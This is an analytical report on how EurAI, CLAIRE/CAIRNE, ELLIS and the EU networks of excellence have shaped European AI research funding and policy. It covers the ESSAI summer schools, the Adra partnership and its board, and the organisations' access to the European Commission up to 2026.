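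The EU has spent over €100 million on the networks, according to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*. The first group received €50 million, so the later five together must have received at least as much. The total is about a tenth of what CLAIRE's 2018 plan implied for a single year.

The Commission counts over 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations in the networks, and nearly 4,000 publications from the first group of networks. The EU spent about €12,500 per publication, much less than a researcher's annual salary, so other funders probably paid for most of the work.

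It is harder to tell whether the networks achieved the call's purpose of making European AI research less fragmented. VISION's final report still opens with the statement that the European AI community "is fragmented", though this text may come from the original proposal. According to CORDIS, the Commission also wrote of "the present fragmentation of AI research in Europe" in its 2022 call for further networks.

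At least one of the five later networks should still be running in December 2026. ELIAS, the sustainability project, runs for 48 months, until 2027. VISION4AI gives 2026 or 2027 as the end of the later projects, so some of the other four may already have finished. According to ELLIS Freiburg, ENFIELD was still active in March 2026, when it held a workshop on trustworthy AI with ELIAS and a newer project, ELLIOT. ELLIOT also has ties to ELLIS and works on open-source AI models, according to ELLIS Alicante's *EU Horizon Europe Projects*.

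## Where do EurAI and the newer networks act together, and who is heard in Brussels?

EurAI has worked with the newer networks mostly on teaching, through a summer school that it ran with TAILOR for several years and has since continued without TAILOR. On EU policy, it signed a budget appeal with CLAIRE and ELLIS in 2020 and helped found Adra, the Commission's partner association for AI, data and robotics, in 2021. CLAIRE was then the most visible of the three in Brussels. By 2026, a few people who hold posts in several organisations seem to have much of the influence.

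### Conferences and summer schools

EurAI held its 2020 conference, ECAI, online, and the newer networks held several events at or alongside it. CLAIRE's founders led a public meeting there on 4 September, which CLAIRE says drew over 140 people. The new TAILOR network ran a two-day workshop with 36 talks. CLAIRE and the European Space Agency held a conference on AI in space alongside ECAI, with more than 200 participants. Giuseppe De Giacomo chaired ECAI's programme, led one of the five themes at the TAILOR workshop and presented CLAIRE's plans for supporting research.

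At its meeting, CLAIRE announced "planned joint works with EurAI" but didn't describe them. No project run by just the two associations seems to have followed. The closest is the series of summer schools that EurAI held with TAILOR, the network that grew out of CLAIRE's bid.

EurAI has run its advanced course, ACAI, since 1989. In 2022 it held the course, on explainable AI, in Barcelona together with TAILOR's summer school. In 2023 EurAI and TAILOR added a much broader programme in Ljubljana, the first ESSAI summer school. It offered 24 one-week courses in six parallel tracks, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *1st European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI)* (2023). ACAI became an extra track of ten invited tutorials on AI for science. The school attracted over 500 participants, according to EurAI's *ESSAI-2027*.

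TAILOR was a partner again in Athens in 2024, the year the project ended. EurAI's *Call for bids to host ESSAI 2027 and 2028* lists no such partner for Bratislava in 2025 or Vienna in 2026. The Vienna school still attracted more than 500 students, about as many as the first school, though two other summer schools held there may have helped. EurAI plans the next school for September 2027 in Calabria.

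The school probably survived because it costs EurAI very little. EurAI's national societies support bids to host it, and the organisers and lecturers work unpaid. EurAI lends the hosts €12,000 to get started and offers students up to €12,000 in travel grants. TAILOR may have made it easier to start a bigger school, but the national societies remained after TAILOR's EU grant ran out.

ESSAI's range also comes close to CLAIRE's slogan of "all of AI". EurAI invites courses on planning and knowledge representation as well as reinforcement learning and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

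### The budget letter and the joint research agenda

On 24 September 2020, CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI published an open letter against cuts to Horizon Europe, whose budget the EU was still negotiating. According to CLAIRE, they asked the European Parliament and the European Council to adopt the programme quickly "with the budget required", and national governments to support the full amount. They also wanted more money for funding schemes that already worked, especially the European Research Council, which pays for basic research. CLAIRE's summary includes no sum and no separate fund for AI, which probably made it easier for three groups with different ideas about AI to sign.

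The EU adopted Horizon Europe with about €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. That included about €4 billion that Parliament had won back in November 2020, after national leaders agreed on a lower budget in July. The letter probably made little difference, since universities and research organisations across Europe were asking for the same thing.

The three associations had also just finished a research agenda with two industry-oriented groups, the Big Data Value Association (BDVA) and euRobotics. They presented it on 22 September as the basis for a public-private partnership, in which the Commission and industry jointly plan and invest in research. The five groups consulted the public only from mid-August to early September, partly during the holidays. CLAIRE says it contributed mainly to the detailed section on AI, but does not say what EurAI or ELLIS wrote.

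CLAIRE gives two dates for the Commission's invitation to work on the partnership. In June 2020 it wrote that the Commission had invited all five groups in May 2019. In September 2020 it wrote that at the end of 2019 the Commission had asked CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI to join the other two.

The later date fits better with what CLAIRE wrote at the time. On 18 December 2019 it reported that the Commission had been developing its proposal with two existing partnerships that "do not represent the core AI community". The Commission had asked Morten Irgens for help "in the twelfth hour", and CLAIRE expected to take part if the plan went ahead. CLAIRE is unlikely to have written this if it had been invited seven months earlier.

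### Adra

The five groups founded Adra on 21 May 2021. On 23 June Adra and the Commission signed an agreement worth €2.6 billion for 2021 to 2030, half from Horizon Europe and half from private investment, according to CLAIRE. If the EU spreads its half evenly, it will spend €130 million a year on AI, data and robotics together. This is about 8 per cent of what the Commission says Horizon Europe spends on AI alone.

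Adra's *About Us* describes the association as "the private side" of the partnership and lists matching research priorities to industrial needs as one of its tasks. Adra's influence comes mainly from its research agenda, in which its board proposes topics, and from its work with the Commission on a funding roadmap. This influence is more useful to a network that wants its subject in the next call for projects than to a federation that runs conferences.

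EurAI had more power in Adra at the start than it has now. Under Adra's *Articles of Association* (2022), the five founders appointed the first board. According to CLAIRE, that board had 18 directors, including Irgens, the vice-president for AI and research, and Emanuela Girardi, who led CLAIRE's advisory group on industry. CLAIRE doesn't identify anyone EurAI appointed.

The founders lost this privilege on 2 March 2023 (Dutch AI coalition, NL AIC, 2023), when Adra's members elected a new board. The articles now divide the seats equally among AI, data and robotics, and equally between industry and research, with none reserved for the founders. EurAI has one vote in Adra's General Assembly, the same as a single university or start-up.

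PAL Robotics, a Spanish robot maker whose chief executive won a seat, listed all 18 elected directors. Fredrik Heintz and Irgens were among the nine from research, and Girardi was among the nine from industry. Heintz had joined EurAI's board in 2020, so he came closest to representing EurAI, but PAL Robotics lists him only as a professor at Linköping. Adra's *Board of Directors Nomination* (2026) planned another election for 20 May 2026, but EurAI no longer has the right to appoint a director.

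Adra's rules also favour founders whose members are laboratories or companies. The *Internal Regulations* (2025) offer new members up to 50 per cent off Adra's fee if they show an invoice from a founding organisation. A university that pays for CAIRNE membership could presumably claim this, but one active in a national AI society probably couldn't, because only the society belongs to EurAI. CAIRNE's free members also seem to get nothing, since the discount depends on the fee they have paid.

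EurAI also cannot easily use Adra to publish its own views. A director who wants to sign a policy paper in Adra's name needs majority approval from the board, and half of the board comes from industry.

### Who has had access to the Commission?

EurAI was well placed to be heard in Brussels in 2018. The Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI that year, and EurAI's new president, Barry O'Sullivan, served as a vice-chair. In 2019 the group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and then recommendations on policy and investment.

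CLAIRE counts ten of its supporters among the group's members. O'Sullivan is presumably one of them, since he had signed up as a supporter, so either organisation can cite his seat as evidence that it was heard. CLAIRE also notes that the Commission formally invited outside comments on the guidelines but not on the recommendations, so it had to pass on its views about investment through individual members of the group.

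CLAIRE then gained direct access to senior politicians. In October 2019 Holger Hoos presented its vision to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at a working dinner. Two weeks later he and Irgens briefed Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, at her request. Ursula von der Leyen visited CLAIRE's Brussels office in February 2020, the day before the Commission published its white paper on AI. CLAIRE had also recruited Robert-Jan Smits, a former head of the Commission's research department, as an adviser.

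These details all come from CLAIRE, which advertised such meetings. EurAI and ELLIS may have had similar meetings that they never announced. CLAIRE's access still didn't get it its central research facility.

CLAIRE could do this partly because it had money and staff. By June 2020 it had 15 support staff in seven offices. It put its sponsorship for that year at over €800,000 in cash and in kind, up from €162,000 in 2018, when it existed for only half the year. ELLIS may now have a similar income, as its unit fees would bring in almost €1 million a year if every unit paid. EurAI doesn't seem to publish its total budget, but it probably works on a much smaller scale, judging by the sums it offers for ESSAI.

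With these resources, CLAIRE could respond to the Commission in detail. In August 2021 it submitted comments on the EU's proposed AI Act and the Commission's plan for coordinating AI policy. It supported the general aim but made 14 recommendations and called the planned funding insufficient. The German AI Prize it shared with ELLIS the next month is much weaker evidence of influence, because a newspaper awarded it.

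The networks of excellence have a more direct route into funding plans. The 2024 version of their joint research agenda sets out nine challenges for AI, data and robotics, and adds safe and reliable foundation models as a new priority. The European Commission calls the agenda "a significant contribution" to Adra's funding roadmap. The Commission funds the networks, so it has some reason to praise them, but the agenda did let researchers close to both CLAIRE and ELLIS propose topics together.

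ELLIS is now trying to get closer to policymakers as well. On 21 October 2026 it announced a permanent office near the European Parliament, in the European Tech Embassy, a building due to open in early 2027. Adra is one of the building's six founding partners. Serge Belongie, the president of ELLIS, expects the office to help it "engage more directly" with research and policy groups. CLAIRE had an office in Brussels more than six years earlier. ELLIS may have relied on its members' own contacts until now.

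The Commission sometimes chooses its advisers directly rather than through associations. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that it appointed two bodies to advise on the AI Act on 1 June 2026. One is a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, with at most three from any country. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Heintz among them. The other is an Advisory Forum of 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* lists two EU agencies and three standards organisations as permanent members, but not EurAI, CAIRNE or ELLIS.

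Several of the best-connected people have links to both EurAI and CLAIRE:

| | EurAI or a member society | CLAIRE (CAIRNE) | Role in EU policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry O'Sullivan | EurAI president, 2018–2020 | Early supporter | Vice-chair of the 2018 expert group |
| Fredrik Heintz | EurAI board from 2020; EU relations in 2025 | Extended core team; led TAILOR | Adra's vice-president for research; AI Act Scientific Panel |
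| Emanuela Girardi | Board of the Italian AI society | Advisory board | President of Adra |
| Holger Hoos | EurAI president after 2024 | Co-founder | Led VISION; briefed Vestager |

Adra's website profile *Emanuela Girardi* lists Girardi's positions. Heintz's case shows most clearly how hard it is to divide up the credit. The European Commission's *The SRIDA Industry Roundtable Discussion* lists him as a speaker on Adra's plans for its 2025–2027 research agenda, but mentions only his positions at Linköping and Adra. If he won support for a topic there, EurAI, CLAIRE and TAILOR could all say that one of their people had done it.

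### Was EurAI overtaken?

There is a good case that EurAI lost influence in Brussels after 2018. Its president helped to lead the Commission's expert group that year, but within two years CLAIRE was meeting some of Europe's most powerful politicians and had far more staff than EurAI appears to have. EurAI then lost its right to appoint directors of Adra. It also doesn't appear to have published any policy statements in 2025 or 2026, when the Commission was setting up RAISE and CAIRNE was criticising it in public.

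The evidence for this silence is fairly thin. EurAI fills its news page with prizes, travel grants and calls for bids, but most items date from 2024. EurAI could also have written to the Commission or met officials without announcing it.

EurAI was probably never far ahead, either. If CLAIRE's account from December 2019 is right, the Commission first prepared its AI partnership with the data and robotics groups, even though EurAI had existed for 37 years. Those groups already ran partnerships with the Commission and, unlike EurAI, could bring in companies. EurAI was invited along with CLAIRE and ELLIS, after CLAIRE had published ten recommendations for the partnership. CLAIRE's campaign may have helped EurAI get invited.

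EurAI's defenders can reply that its charter gives it a different job, that of promoting AI science and teaching. It does that well through ECAI and ESSAI, neither of which needs an office in Brussels. Campaigning on EU funding would also be harder for EurAI than for CLAIRE, because some of EurAI's member societies are outside the EU and have different interests.

This reply is only partly convincing. EurAI's statutes allow it to work on European policy, and it has put Heintz in charge of EU relations, so it evidently wants some say in that policy. Having Hoos as president as well gave EurAI excellent contacts but also tied it closely to CAIRNE. A EurAI member who disagrees with CAIRNE about a "CERN for AI" has no separate EurAI position to cite.
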